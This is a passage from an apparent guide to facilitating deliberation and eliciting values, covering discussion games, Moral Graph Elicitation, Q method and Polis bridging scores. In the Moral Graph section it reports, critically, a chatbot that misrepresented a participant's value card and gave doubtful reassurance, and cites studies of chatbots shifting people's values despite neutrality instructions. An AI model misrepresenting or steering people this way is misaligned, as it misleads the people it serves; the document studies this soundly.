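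Better conduct did not lead to more learning. The average score on a test of facts about the topic rose from 0.47 to 0.71 in the groups without a game, from 0.58 to 0.61 with voting and from 0.56 to 0.64 with partners, although none of these changes was statistically significant. The games may have distracted students, or people may remember more from a heated argument. Students' self-reported confidence that they could understand politics rose with the voting game, but the differences between the three conditions could be due to chance.

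Students may have interrupted less only because they wanted votes, but the change is still useful to a facilitator because it let others finish speaking.

### Playing an invented character

A less personal way to take another point of view is to play a character. In the card game @Stake, players get a role such as mayor, business owner or youth activist, with a short biography and two secret aims. Each round starts with a question, such as how to make the neighbourhood more youth-friendly. Players each have 60 seconds to pitch an idea in character, and then the group has 90 seconds for questions. One player, the "decider", picks the winning idea. The player who pitched it wins tokens, and players whose secret aims are part of it get bonus points.

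The designers tried the game in New York's participatory budgeting, at meetings of the volunteers who turn residents' ideas into proposals. Three meetings played @Stake and three played a trivia quiz about the district, with about 40 people at each. An early report, *@Stake* (Gordon, Michelson and Haas, 2016), called the results encouraging and said that the game's players showed a greater capacity for empathy, but gave no figures. The fuller account, *Civic Creativity* (Gordon, Haas and Michelson, 2017), described the survey results as "largely inconclusive" and reported no effect on learning or on people's sense that they could make a difference.

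In the survey, @Stake players who said they had learned from another player were also more likely to say they had come up with a new idea for their community. The correlation was 0.57 for @Stake and 0.09 for the quiz. The researchers looked at several correlations, so this one may be a coincidence. It also doesn't show that @Stake players learned more or had more ideas than quiz players. In follow-up interviews with seven players, some said the game had helped them understand other people's interests.

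Some players disliked the competition. One group, which had reportedly come to push through its own project, left when it heard there would be a game. Invented characters are also a problem for people in a real dispute, because a resident who plays "the business owner" has to guess what business owners care about, and no one at the table may be able to correct them. In Afsahi's game, the player's partner is there and can correct them.

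### Stories and values before a price

Kenter and colleagues held 11 workshops on marine conservation with divers and sea anglers in Britain to test what happens when people talk about their values before putting a monetary value on something. Participants said what one-off donation they would make to protect a series of imaginary sites. They had already answered the same kind of question in the online survey.

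Each workshop lasted about four hours. After 40 minutes on marine life and conservation policy, each participant named an amount alone, and the group then discussed what amount would be fair. They spent the next 40 minutes on stories and values, thinking about their favourite places on the coast or underwater and telling the group about an experience there. One diver, an atheist, described water so clear and full of life that it was like being in a cathedral. Anglers talked more about solitude and relief from pressure at work.

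Participants then used a "values compass", a sheet with the items from Schwartz's list of values. Each person marked the five that mattered most to them, shared any they wished to, and discussed how these values related to the stories and to the amounts they had given. People most often chose enjoying life and protecting the environment. The discussion also showed what people meant by some broader terms. For anglers, social justice could mean keeping the coast open to people on low incomes who had no other way to relax.

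Afterwards, participants valued a new set of sites, first alone and then as a group.

| Stage | Average amount | Change from survey |
|---|---|---|
| Online survey, alone | £8.86 | |
| After information, alone | £9.22 | +4% |
| After information, in a group | £5.72 | −35% |
| After stories and values, alone | £7.28 | −18% |
| After stories and values, in a group | £4.30 | −51% |

The two group figures don't show that talking about values makes people less generous, because people were answering a different question in the groups. Alone, they had said what they themselves would pay, whereas in groups they said what it would be fair to ask of all divers and anglers, some of whom have little money. The private figure after the stories is easier to compare with the earlier private ones, but by then people had also discussed a fair price in a group. The workshops all followed the same order, so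 there is no way to separate the effect of the stories from that of the discussion.

The sample was also small. Of the 95 people who took part in both the survey and a workshop, Kenter and colleagues excluded 45 per cent for giving a protest answer at some stage, which left 52. Such exclusions are common in studies that put a price on nature, but people who reject the question may have the strongest values, so an exercise meant to elicit values should include their objections in its results.

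Participants said they felt more confident in their workshop answers than in their survey answers. Most wanted decision-makers to use the workshop answers, and most of those preferred the group figures. This is good evidence that people found the process acceptable, but weaker evidence of how it would work between opponents, since divers and anglers turned out to share strong values about the sea. Their support for restrictions on dredging and trawling grew during the workshops, which had recruited no commercial fishing crews.

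### Preparing with a chatbot or recorded voices

Some researchers have used AI to prepare people for a discussion rather than to run it. Li and colleagues randomly assigned 1,173 Americans to one of three seven-minute tasks. Some talked to a chatbot that asked them what they thought, which of their beliefs were assumptions, and how an opponent might reason. The chatbot had instructions to stay neutral and not to press anyone to change their mind. Others answered similar questions in writing on their own, and the rest watched an unrelated video. Participants then discussed a policy by text in 391 groups of three. The policies were work requirements for Medicaid, an end to federal funding for public broadcasting, and live facial recognition by the police.

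A language model scored the quality of the discussion, the main outcome, on features such as justification, respect for counterarguments and attempts to build consensus. Groups that had prepared with the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than those that had watched the video, which means about 62 per cent of the chatbot groups did better than the median video group. They also scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than groups that had prepared in writing. The researchers found a benefit only in groups whose members disagreed at the start. Li and colleagues had people check a sample of 108 messages, but the same model was both chatbot and judge, so its scores may have been biased towards the style of argument it had encouraged.

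Self-reports changed less. Before the discussion, people who had used the chatbot reported slightly more empathy for opponents, and a slightly better understanding of their reasons, than people who had written alone. Most of the differences between the three conditions had faded after the discussion. People who had written alone did not have better discussions, and they ended up with slightly more extreme positions than people who had watched the video. This is a reason to ask "why" questions in conversation rather than on a worksheet.

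The experiment also gives facilitators a reason to collect the first private answer before people use the chatbot. Afterwards, 30 per cent of people changed their rating of the policy, and a first answer collected then would miss part of that change. But 17 per cent changed their rating after the unrelated video, so small differences between two private answers may mean very little, even when the answers are only minutes apart.

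*Agora* lets one person practice finding common ground without live opponents. Ravi and colleagues first had an AI interview 90 Americans about the minimum wage and about hiring domestic or foreign workers. Users draft a policy, and a language model predicts how strongly each interviewee would support it. Users can then click on an interviewee to hear 60 to 90 seconds of that person's own voice explaining the experiences and reasons behind the predicted view. In the trial, 44 students tried to write policies that would win as much support as possible. Some had the full version, and others saw only the distribution of predicted support.

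Students who could hear the voices rated their understanding of other people at an average of 5.60 out of 7, compared with 4.72 for the rest. The other four self-report scales showed no significant difference. A language model also scored the students' policies from 0 to 1 for acknowledging opposing views. Students who could hear the voices averaged 0.59, compared with 0.31 for the rest, although those who had heard the reasons had more to acknowledge. This difference in their writing doesn't show that they would listen better to an opponent in person.

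Both groups of students ended with about the same predicted support, 70 to 75 per cent. Some of the students without the voices reached it by making their policies vaguer, and one admitted trying to "convolute the statement" instead of considering more points of view. A facilitator who pushes a group towards a sentence everyone can sign creates a similar temptation to be vague.

### When a session is going wrong

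Unequal participation is the easiest problem to detect. A facilitator can tally who speaks and who gets cut off, since impressions are unreliable in a lively discussion. If two people dominate, timed turns are the simplest remedy. If they keep interrupting, the group can review its rules and start voting for the best deliberator, which avoids a public reprimand. Talking to them privately during the break may also help.

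Someone who has said nothing for 20 minutes may have nothing to add, or may have given up. "Any thoughts?" is easy to brush off, so a narrow question works better, as it did for the student who had a view on inheritance. People who don't like speaking to the whole table can talk in pairs or write on a card.

When everyone seems to agree quickly, the facilitator should ask each person to write down what the group has agreed, and then read the answers out. If the answers differ, the group has more to discuss. If they are the same but vague, it helps to ask what the statement would rule out. For example, people who want to keep a hospital's emergency department and people who want to close it could all accept "We all want good care for everyone". If people start looking to one expert before they answer, the expert can answer only questions of fact until everyone else has given their view.

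When people repeat the same points with growing impatience, or answer something nobody said, more time won't help. The facilitator should stop the discussion and have each side restate the other's view, or swap positions for a round if everyone is willing. If people are only trading arguments for and against the plan, another round of stories can bring them back to what they care about.

Some people will object to the exercise itself. Gordon and colleagues suggest giving everyone a written explanation of a game and its purpose beforehand. Anyone who finds a role or a game silly should be able to skip it and still sort the cards. If someone rejects the question, the facilitator should record their reasons and not count them as undecided.

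If the talk turns to insults, or someone is too upset to continue, the facilitator should end the discussion. Willing participants can still do the second sort, but the organisers should report how the session ended. The first private answers remain usable because everyone gave them before the conversation began.

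## Interviews by a language model and the moral graph

In one evening, a facilitator can ask six or seven people why a value matters to them. Moral Graph Elicitation uses a language model to ask this question, so hundreds of people can answer separately. They never meet, but each judges values that other participants described. Klingefjord and colleagues designed the method to decide which values ChatGPT and similar systems should follow when answering contentious questions.

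### From a slogan to a value card

The method follows Charles Taylor in seeking criteria that people use when they choose and don't hold merely as a means to something else. A value card has a title, a one-sentence summary and a list of several such criteria, each described as something the person pays attention to.

Few people describe their values this way without help. In the trial, participants picked one of three questions that a user might ask ChatGPT. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asked what she should do. In another, a parent asked how to make a ten-year-old behave when he refused to do his homework. In the third, a user asked what weapons the January 6th rioters had used. The chatbot then asked what ChatGPT should consider in its reply, and many people answered with a rule or a slogan.

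To get past a slogan, the chatbot could ask what good thing a rule protects. For instance, someone may want the girl to talk to a religious leader because she needs a wise mentor. The chatbot could also ask about a time when the participant had lived by the value, or about someone they admired for it and what that person would pay attention to. Before writing the card, it checked that the criteria were more than means to an end.

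In one published transcript, this questioning led a participant from general statements to a personal experience. They began by saying that abortion is murder and that the girl should do what Jesus would want. When the chatbot asked for a personal experience, they quoted a commandment. When it asked again, they said they had thought they were pregnant in college, and would have had an abortion because they were more concerned about themselves. They remembered being scared and worried. They said they now tried to think of how others would feel, and looked to the Bible for guidance.

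The same transcript shows how a card can misrepresent a participant. The chatbot's card, "Religious Adherence", listed feelings of loyalty and blessing, which the participant had not mentioned, and left out their fear and their concern for others. The participant accepted the card only for Christians, saying that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow their own faith would be encouraging a lie. The chatbot replied that the card was personal and would not guide ChatGPT's conversations with all users. The participant refused again, then agreed on condition that it applied "only with fellow Christians". The chatbot thanked them and ended the interview without adding the condition to the card.

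Its reassurance was also doubtful. The authors work at a research organisation, the Meaning Alignment Institute, whose early report on the trial, *OpenAI x DFT*, describes the goal as a single model that people of all ideologies and cultures can consider wise. A participant's card could therefore affect how the model talks to everyone.

### Three cards for honesty

Cards of this kind can separate values that share a name. Klingefjord and colleagues give three examples that people might all call "honesty".

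| Card | What the person pays attention to |
|---|---|
| Epistemic Humility | Doubts about their own claim, the line between fact and speculation, evidence against their view |
| Honest Exchange | Whether their words could mislead, details that complete the picture, openings for the other person to speak |
| Embodied Authenticity | Whether their words feel true as they say them, chances to speak from the heart even when it is risky |

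Suppose an official presents the plan to close the town's emergency department. A resident who values epistemic humility wants to know how strong the evidence on survival is. One who values honest exchange wants the official to check what people think "closure" means. One who values authenticity wants to know whether the official would be happy to live forty minutes from a hospital. All three would rank "honesty" first in a one-word sort, but a speech could satisfy one of them and leave the others feeling deceived.

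The software also merges cards that express the same value. It compares each new card with those already in the pool, and a language model judges whether people following either card would pay attention to exactly the same things. If so, the participant sees the existing card and says how well it represents them. Because of this merging, 500 people produced only 85 cards. In a check afterwards, 95 per cent said their merged card represented them well.

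### Stories about becoming wiser

The next stage relates the cards to each other. Klingefjord and colleagues reject a simple vote for two reasons. Values depend on context, so a city dweller and a parent of ten may need different ones. People also learn, and a vote favours what most people think now over what some have come to understand.

Their alternative draws on Taylor and the philosopher Ruth Chang. Taylor describes moving from one value to another as a gain when the new value corrects an error or omission in the old one. Chang describes more comprehensive values, which show how to balance narrower ones, such as when to put honesty before tact. Klingefjord and colleagues combine these ideas by defining one value as wiser than another in a given context if a person who has learned to choose by the first no longer needs the second there.

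People would find it hard to apply this definition to two bare lists of criteria, so GPT-4 writes a first-person story for each comparison. It first groups cards that could plausibly be wiser and less wise versions of each other. For a pair, it then states what both cards were really about, what the new value makes clearer, and how each criterion on the old card changes, and bases the story on this.

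One story in the trial, about motivation, linked "Inspiring Discipline" to "Igniting Curiosity". The narrator used to stick to routines and push for achievement, but often felt exhausted. A chat with a friend about astronomy led to hours of happy reading, with "no need for discipline or force". The narrator concludes that curiosity leads to more enjoyable and lasting growth.

Each participant read three stories and said whether the person in each had become wiser. When most people who judged a story agreed that the person had, the software drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. According to the Meaning Alignment Institute, the software dropped an arrow if a substantial minority thought it should point the other way, or if the answers were too scattered. Participants could also judge that two values were separate concerns. For example, they saw no clear order between igniting curiosity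 and fostering a healthy family environment, so there is no arrow between them.

### How the ranking works

The finished network is the moral graph. Klingefjord and colleagues find the leading values for each context with PageRank, a method invented to rank web pages. An arrow from a high-ranking card raises a card's rank more than an arrow from a card that nobody considers an improvement on another.

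In an example with four cards, arrows run from B to A, from C to A, and from A to D. An imaginary reader starts at a random card and keeps moving. With a probability of 0.85, known as the damping factor, the reader follows an arrow from the current card. Otherwise, the reader jumps to any of the four cards at random. No arrow leaves D, so a reader there always jumps, with an equal chance of landing on each card. A card's score is the share of time the reader spends on it.

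Every card receives about 0.125 from the random jumps. The rest comes along the arrows.

| Card | Arrows pointing to it | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| C | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| A | 2 | 0.125 + 0.85 × (0.125 + 0.125) | 0.34 |
| D | 1 | 0.125 + 0.85 × 0.34 | 0.41 |

A has two direct votes and D has only one, but D wins because its vote comes from the card that B and C led to. Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to filling an unusual job. A vote by everyone in the world will pick someone widely known. If everyone instead names the best person they know, and the recruiter follows the referrals, they may lead to an expert most people have never heard of.

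The ranking of A and D depends on the damping factor. At 0.5 they would tie, and below that A would win. At 0.85, D's one arrow keeps it ahead of A until at least seven cards point to A. A single comparison can therefore outweigh six others, so it needs to be sound.

The ranking also assumes that if A is wiser than B and D is wiser than A, then D is wiser than B. Nobody in the example compared D with B or C. If A improves on B because it is kinder, and D improves on A because it is better informed, D may lack the kindness that made people prefer A. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and say that it seems to hold for at least one step, but that longer chains need more research.

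### The trial with 500 Americans

Klingefjord and colleagues published the trial's full results in 2024. The trial used GPT-4, which is now several generations old, so today's models might interview people better or worse. The 500 participants were representative of the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. With the chatbot's help, 97 per cent produced a card. The finished graph had 100 arrows.

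After the process, 89.1 per cent of participants felt well represented, 70.3 per cent said they had learned something about other people's values, and 75.2 per cent said they had gained respect for other participants. People whose first answer had sounded ideological felt as well represented as everyone else.

Each person also saw their own value next to two neighbours in the finished graph, one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise. When asked, 89 per cent said their value had ended up in a fair position. Elsewhere, the paper gives 89 per cent as the share of people with a "less wise" value who endorsed the winning value ahead of their own. That is a much stronger claim, because a person can accept that the ranking was fair and still prefer their own value.

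For comparison, the researchers ran two consultations on Polis, where people vote on each other's short statements, each with a representative sample of 300 Americans. One repeated an earlier consultation about rules for a chatbot, and the other used the abortion question. The interviews scored higher on every relevant survey question, such as whether people trusted the process and whether their contributions expressed what they cared about. That may only be because people prefer talking about themselves to voting on strangers' comments. The comparison shows that the interviews were the better experience, but it doesn't test whether they recorded people's values more accurately.

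The researchers also wanted to know whether the ranking brings out expertise. They found 60 interviews in which a participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion. The most common value was "Informed Autonomy", which appeared in 22 per cent, or about 13, of these interviews. As the researchers added more people's judgements, this card rose to the top of the PageRank results but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes. This is encouraging, but it is only one example. The other 47 or so interviews produced 19 different values, and the researchers did not report how those ranked.

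When participants chose values for their question from a mixed set, they picked cards written for other questions about as often as cards written for their own (38.3 and 38.2 per cent). Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the cards apply to new situations. It could also mean that the cards are fairly generic, which would fit poorly with a method that treats values as highly dependent on context. The software had also preselected cards that resembled the participant's own, so a good fit was likely in either case.

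### How much did people agree on?

The Meaning Alignment Institute reports that Republicans and Democrats brought up slightly different values but often agreed that a third value was wiser than either of theirs. Of 71 possible arrows with enough votes, the researchers removed only two because people disagreed about their direction. The institute concludes that disagreement about values is at least partly an illusion, caused by slogans that hide what people care about.

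The trial offers some support for this, but participants considered only how ChatGPT should respond to a girl who is considering an abortion, not whether abortion is wrong or should be legal. The institute itself says that they agreed on the values for the response "despite having different views about abortion itself". People who disagree about the hospital closure could likewise agree on how a nurse should talk to a worried patient and still disagree just as much about the closure.

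The definition of a value also excludes much of the conflict in advance. A person may uphold "Life is sacred" in its own right, but the interviewer treats it as a starting point and looks for something more personal behind it. The institute says in a footnote that a rule does not always have a value beneath it, and that the chatbot then tends to find "something else that really matters to the user". Two people may both care about that other thing and still disagree about the rule. Klingefjord and colleagues reply that people adopt rules for many reasons, including peer pressure, and that participants recognised the cards as what they cared about. That is a reasonable answer for someone repeating a slogan they have hardly thought about, but it is less convincing for the participant who told the chatbot three times that their value applied only to Christians.

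The low number of disputed arrows is weaker evidence than it looks. People judged only pairs that GPT-4 had already grouped as more and less wise versions of each other, so they rarely compared values with nothing in common. Participants also read the stories closest to their own value, so the people judging an arrow may have been quite like-minded. Few people judged each arrow. With three stories each, 500 people could make at most 1,500 judgements, or an average of 15 for each of the 100 arrows.

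When people could not agree, which by the researchers' count happened about 4 per cent of the time, the researchers left the conflict out. They also ignored the arrows in one small cycle, where following the arrows to wiser values leads back to the start. They call this cautious, because the graph then contains no recommendation where there is no agreement and leaves the AI system some discretion. For conflicts that no balancing value can resolve, they suggest separate personalised models or a vote. This approach is sensible for a system that has to answer millions of users. But in an exercise between opponents, the omitted conflicts may be the most important finding, so the organisers should publish them alongside the graph.

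### Could the stories lead people?

The story about astronomy is one-sided. Its narrator tries discipline and feels tired, then tries curiosity and feels alive. It also concerns an adult with a hobby, whereas the parent had asked about a boy who wouldn't do his homework. One could easily write the opposite story, in which someone chases every new interest, finishes nothing, and discovers that a daily routine makes their curiosity worth having. If readers of that story also said the narrator had become wiser, the arrow would depend more on how the story was told than on the values.

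Klingefjord and colleagues concede that the model could bias the method, and that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. They hope to replace the generated stories with real ones from participants' interviews. That would remove some of the model's influence, although people tend to describe a change of mind from the point of view they ended up with. Showing each pair in both directions, to different people, would test more directly how much the stories sway them.

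Several of the winning values favour self-direction over tradition and conformity, in Schwartz's terms. Participants preferred curiosity to discipline, and helping people think critically to listing viewpoints for them. "Informed Autonomy" did well on abortion. In the part of the graph about religion, the winner was "Faith-anchored personal growth", which stresses a person's own relationship with their faith and their own conscience. The participant who refused to encourage "a false religion" had their card in that part of the graph, and the winning card leaves out that refusal.

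Americans may really hold these views, since people in most countries rate self-direction above tradition. But language models can produce the same pattern by mistake. The model in *AI and My Values* used a month of chats to predict 20 people's answers to Schwartz's questionnaire, and it overestimated self-direction and underestimated tradition. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) found that, in moral advice, models agreed with people on dilemmas where most people agree, but relied on a narrower set of values than people did on divisive ones. Prompting the models to consider more values substantially reduced the gap. Neither study examined stories like those in the trial, so they show only that the bias is plausible.

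The interview itself can also affect people's answers. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, chatbots shifted people towards personal concerns even though they were instructed not to recommend anything or argue for any value. The shift was 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, compared with people who read a fixed AI-written text. People also reused words and ideas from their own chats in the advice they wrote afterwards. The chatbot in Moral Graph Elicitation goes further and proposes the wording of the value.

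### Satisfaction is not accuracy

People can be happy with a card that is wrong. In *AI and My Values*, 13 of the 20 participants were convinced by the end that AI can understand human values, despite the errors in its predictions. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, people's opinions of the chatbots did not predict whose values had shifted. That paper also cites an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which a chatbot instructed to change people's moral judgements did so for two weeks, while a neutral one had no effect. Participants found the two about equally likeable and convincing, so a satisfaction survey would not have shown which one changed their judgements.

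In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) make much the same point about methods that store values as free text. When people describe their values in long conversations with an AI system, they write, it becomes hard to tell what users would have said on their own from what they accepted at the model's suggestion. User satisfaction may then reflect "subtle manipulation". They argue that a structured format like the value card filters out slogans and passing wishes. All three authors of the 2024 paper also co-wrote this one.

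The structure does help guard against slogans. A third party that wants to spread a phrase has to get people to connect it with choices they have made, which is harder than getting them to repeat it. But the card comes out of a long conversation with a model, so the structure protects less against the interviewer's own suggestions. Loyalty and blessing fitted the format well. Edelman and colleagues list the difference between genuine moral help and subtle manipulation as an open research question.

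The institute warned that participants in the survey had rated only the process, because no AI system was yet using the graph. It said satisfaction would probably fall once the graph had consequences that some participants disliked.

An organiser can check a card's accuracy in several ways. Participants could describe a recent choice in writing before the interview, and someone who hasn't seen the card before could judge whether the two match. A second interview by a different model, a week later, would show whether the card depends on the interviewer. Participants could also try to pick out their own card from a few plausible decoys, since a person who can't has accepted a description that would suit almost anyone.

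### What has followed

The 2024 paper said its authors were training a model on a new, larger moral graph and would soon know whether users preferred it. In the grant proposal *Wise AI*, Klingefjord promised an open model, a data set, an evaluation by crowd workers and an academic paper. The final report on the grant says only that the rest of the funding had come from other sources, and refers readers to the institute's newsletter.

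The Meaning Alignment Institute did release a model in 2024, *WiseLLama-8B*, a small open model that marks which parts of its answers were inspired by a value. A language model identified what to pay attention to in each user's situation and generated the training conversations, so the values came from a model's reasoning rather than from interviews with the public. The release has no accompanying paper. In a list of projects, the institute also describes its planned larger moral graph as "synthetic".

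*Full-Stack Alignment* extends the theory to markets, negotiations and regulation, and uses the 2024 trial as a case study. Edelman and colleagues describe the wider approach as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations, and ask whether Moral Graph Elicitation can work with larger and more diverse populations. The method has not been tested in other countries and cultures. No second trial with human participants appears to have been published, so the evidence of agreement comes from one sample and one model.

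### Moral profiles from a role-playing game

Interviews depend on what people say about themselves. In *Beyond Value Elicitation*, De Ninno, Inverardi and Belotti (2025) propose having people make choices in a role-playing game and using a language model to describe the values behind those choices. Unlike players of @Stake, who take on invented characters, these players act as themselves in an imaginary situation.

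Ten people played in two groups. The story was about an online scam and digital privacy, and a researcher described each scene and played the other characters. In one scene, a concierge asks for help setting up an account and a secure password. The players don't know that he has a useful lead, so their decision shows how they weigh being kind against wasting time. Players could ask ChatGPT for advice during the game, and they kept diaries of their decisions, feelings and disagreements. Afterwards, they discussed how the game compared with their own lives.

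The researchers gave GPT-4o this material, along with the design of the game and some background on anthropology, and asked it to write a narrative profile of each player that described tensions and avoided fixed labels. The profile of one player, G05, described someone who knew the risks of sharing personal data but gave out an email address when the others pressed for it, and later regretted it. A card that said "privacy" would not have shown that gap between belief and action.

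A few days later, the players answered ten yes-or-no questions about new situations, such as whether to scan a QR code on a flyer for a discount. The model predicted 81 per cent of the answers correctly. It was right 68 per cent of the time without the anthropological material, and 51 per cent of the time, about chance, with only the players' data and no background on the game.

The improvement is promising, but 100 answers from ten people are too few to establish its size. Many of the questions had an obviously cautious answer, so a fairer comparison would include a program that always predicts caution. De Ninno and colleagues say they used prediction to check whether the profiles were adequate, not to show that the model can forecast behaviour. Prediction is an imperfect check even for that purpose, because someone who cares a great deal about privacy may still scan a suspicious code out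 of ignorance.

The player G08 illustrates the problem. G08 had worked in law enforcement, sounded like an expert and often influenced the group, but deferred to the others when unsure, so the game never tested that expertise. In the questionnaire, G08 made choices that didn't fit the expert image, including scanning the code, and the model predicted only six of the ten answers. De Ninno and colleagues conclude that a profile also has to cover how well someone understands the subject. They suggest correcting the profile over several rounds of new scenarios, but have not yet tried this.

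When people disagree, group play also makes it harder to learn what each of them wants. G05's decision to share an email address was partly the group's, so the organisers would need to have each player choose privately before each discussion. The profiles are long paragraphs about individuals, without a common list of values, so an analyst could not simply count what two players share. The profiles could help opponents understand each other, provided that each player has corrected their own first.

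## Finding shared ground in the answers

Suppose 100 residents have voted on ten statements about the town's emergency department. They fall into two groups, one of 80 and one of 20, and people in each group tend to vote like the rest of their group. If everyone in the larger group endorses a statement and everyone in the smaller group rejects it, the statement has 80 per cent support. A report that ranked statements by total support could call it a shared value, although one whole group rejected it.

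Average ratings hide divisions too. A card that half the room rates 10 and the other half rates 0 has the same average as a card everybody rates 5. An analyst looking for shared ground therefore has to decide what the groups are and then examine each one separately. Organisers can define the groups in advance, for instance as supporters and opponents of the closure. Q method and the online platform Polis derive them from the answers instead, which can reveal a division nobody expected.

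### How Q method finds viewpoints

A Q study begins by collecting things people say about a topic, from sources such as interviews, newspapers and talk shows. The researcher chooses a varied set of statements, typically 40 to 80 (Zabala and Pascual, 2016, *Bootstrapping Q Methodology to Improve the Understanding of Human Perspectives*), and prints each on a card. Participants place the cards on a grid that has a fixed number of spaces in each column, so they can't give every statement the highest ranking. A small grid for 20 cards might run from −3 to +3, with room for two cards at each end and four in the middle.

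The analyst then correlates people instead of questions, measuring how closely one person's whole grid resembles another's. An ordinary survey analysis might instead test whether people who rate security highly also rate tradition highly. *A Primer on Q Methodology* (Brown, 1993) compares two grids of 20 statements by squaring the difference between the two placements of each card and adding up the squares, which gives 220. Dividing that by 132, the sum of the squared placements in both grids, and subtracting the result from 1 gives a correlation of −0.67, which means the two people mostly disagree.

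Thirty participants produce 435 such correlations. Factor analysis reduces them to a few factors, each of which is a typical grid that some participants roughly share. A person's loading on a factor is the correlation between their grid and the typical one. The analyst usually rotates the factors, adjusting them to make the pattern of loadings easier to read. Software can do this by a mathematical rule, or researchers can do it by judgement, and Brown says the two approaches often give quite different results.

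Only people who clearly belong to a factor help to define it. Zabala's *qmethod*, a paper about software for Q studies, gives one rule for deciding who qualifies. A person's loading on the factor has to exceed 1.96 divided by the square root of the number of statements, which is 0.31 for 40 statements. Its square also has to exceed the sum of the squares of that person's other loadings. The analyst averages the grids of the people who qualify, giving more weight to those with higher loadings. This produces a score for each statement in standard deviations, so a score of +1.3 means that these people placed the card well above their average one. The analyst then reads all the scores together with what participants said about their choices, and describes the factor in words as a viewpoint.

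### Testing for consensus

To decide whether two viewpoints share a statement, the analyst checks whether the gap between its two scores is larger than chance would explain. The usual assumption is that a person who repeated the sort would match their first attempt with a correlation of 0.80. If *p* people define a viewpoint, its reliability is

0.8*p* / (1 + 0.8(*p* − 1)).

For six people, that is 4.8/5, or 0.96. The standard error of each score is the square root of 1 − 0.96, which is 0.2. The standard error of the gap between two such viewpoints is the square root of 0.2² + 0.2², or about 0.28. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.55, the smallest gap that is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

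The statement "People without a car should be able to reach emergency care" is shared if it scores 1.3 in one viewpoint and 1.1 in the other. A statement that scores 1.4 in one and −0.6 in the other divides them. When there are more than two viewpoints, a statement is a consensus statement only if its scores don't differ significantly between any two of them.

Studies with fewer participants will tend to find more consensus because the test is worse at detecting differences in small groups. With two people defining each viewpoint, the gap has to reach 0.92 to count as a difference, but with 20 it has to reach only 0.31. Zabala and Pascual also object that the formula gives every statement in a viewpoint the same margin of error. They propose repeating the analysis many times on random resamples of the participants to see how much each statement's score changes.

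A small gap also doesn't show that anyone likes the statement. If two viewpoints both score it at −1.5, the people who hold them reject it, and if both score it near 0, those people may not care about it. Zabala and Pascual add that a consensus statement may be ambiguous, or so taboo that nobody wants to take a position on it. To count as a shared value, a statement needs a high score in every viewpoint as well as a small gap.

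### Quarrelling scholars and care-home residents

Brown's example, an argument among academics about Q method itself, shows how little a consensus between opponents may contain. Brown sorted 20 statements from the argument, then sorted them nine more times as he thought other people or schools of thought would. The analysis produced three viewpoints, two of which were nearly opposite (correlation −0.88).

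Brown treats a gap of two columns on the grid as significant. By that rule, the two opposed viewpoints agreed on six of the 20 statements, but all six were between −1 and +1 on both grids, so the agreement covered only statements that mattered little to either side. All three viewpoints shared only one statement, that there is more to the method than the sorting technique, and it was no higher than +1 on any grid. Because Brown filled in every grid himself, the result demonstrates the analysis but is not evidence of what the other scholars thought.

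Ludlow, Churruca and colleagues (2021), in *Aged care residents' prioritization of care*, asked 38 people in five Australian care homes to sort 34 aspects of their care from −4 to +4. The residents' priorities fell into four viewpoints, though they were not opponents. Spiritual activities ranked highest in the first. Keeping the family informed scored +4 in the second but −1 in the third, which centred on self-reliance. Getting help from staff quickly carried the most weight in the fourth.

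Across the whole sample, residents gave priority to respect, the management of their medical conditions and independence. But independence ranked only +1 in the viewpoint centred on family, compared with +4 in two others. One resident explained that independence couldn't come first for someone who now depended on other people. Ludlow and colleagues also had residents think aloud as they sorted, and found that people with different viewpoints could give a card the same rank for different reasons. Seven of the 38 residents fitted none of the four viewpoints, so a test for consensus between the viewpoints would leave out their grids.

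Q method can show that a viewpoint exists, but not how common it is. Brown notes that even Q studies of public opinion rarely involve more than 50 people, who are chosen for variety. In the care homes, a viewpoint shared by four residents counted as much in the comparison as one shared by 12.

### How Polis scores a statement

Polis, which dates from 2012, can handle thousands of people because nobody has to sort a whole deck. Participants vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one short statement at a time, and they can add statements for others to vote on. The software then places people who vote alike close together on a two-dimensional map and divides them into opinion groups.

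Polis looks for bridging statements, which have support in every opinion group. For each statement, it estimates how likely a random member of each group is to agree. The estimate is (agrees + 1)/(votes + 2), so a group that hasn't voted on the statement yet starts at one half. Polis then multiplies the groups' estimates to get the statement's score. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, the developers' explanation, says the aim is to let even one small group that is united against a statement keep that statement's score low.

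Suppose that in the town of 100 residents, 78 people in the larger group and two in the smaller one agree that the emergency department should stay open whatever it costs. Overall support is 80 per cent, but the score is only 79/82 × 3/22, or 0.13. If 56 people in the larger group and 14 in the smaller one agree that nobody should wait more than an hour for emergency care, overall support is lower, at 70 per cent, but the score is higher, at 57/82 × 15/22, or 0.47.

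Scores calculated as a product are not comparable between conversations with different numbers of groups. Seventy per cent support in each of two groups gives a score of about 0.49, but in each of five groups it gives about 0.17. Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Structure of Bridging* that a product can also favour uneven support. They compare Polis with Remesh, another deliberation platform, where organisers usually define the groups in advance and a statement's score is its lowest approval rate in any group. Adding a third statement to the example shows the difference.

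| Statement | Agree, group of 80 | Agree, group of 20 | Overall | Polis score | Lowest group rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the department open whatever it costs | 78 | 2 | 80% | 0.13 | 10% |
| Nobody should wait more than an hour | 56 | 14 | 70% | 0.47 | 70% |
| Older people should get free transport | 48 | 20 | 68% | 0.57 | 60% |

The winner depends on the measure. Keeping the department open wins on the total, the limit on waiting wins on the lowest rate, and free transport wins on the product. There is a case for the limit on waiting, which appeals equally to both groups, and for free transport, which has the support of everyone in the smaller group and a majority of the larger one. Organisers should choose the measure before they see the votes, so that they can't use it to choose the winner.

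### Where the opinion groups come from

Both measures depend on how the analyst draws the groups. Suppose the software splits the 80 residents into two groups of 40, and the limit on waiting has 40 supporters in one group and 16 in the other. The limit's Polis score falls from 0.47 to 0.27, although nobody has changed their vote.

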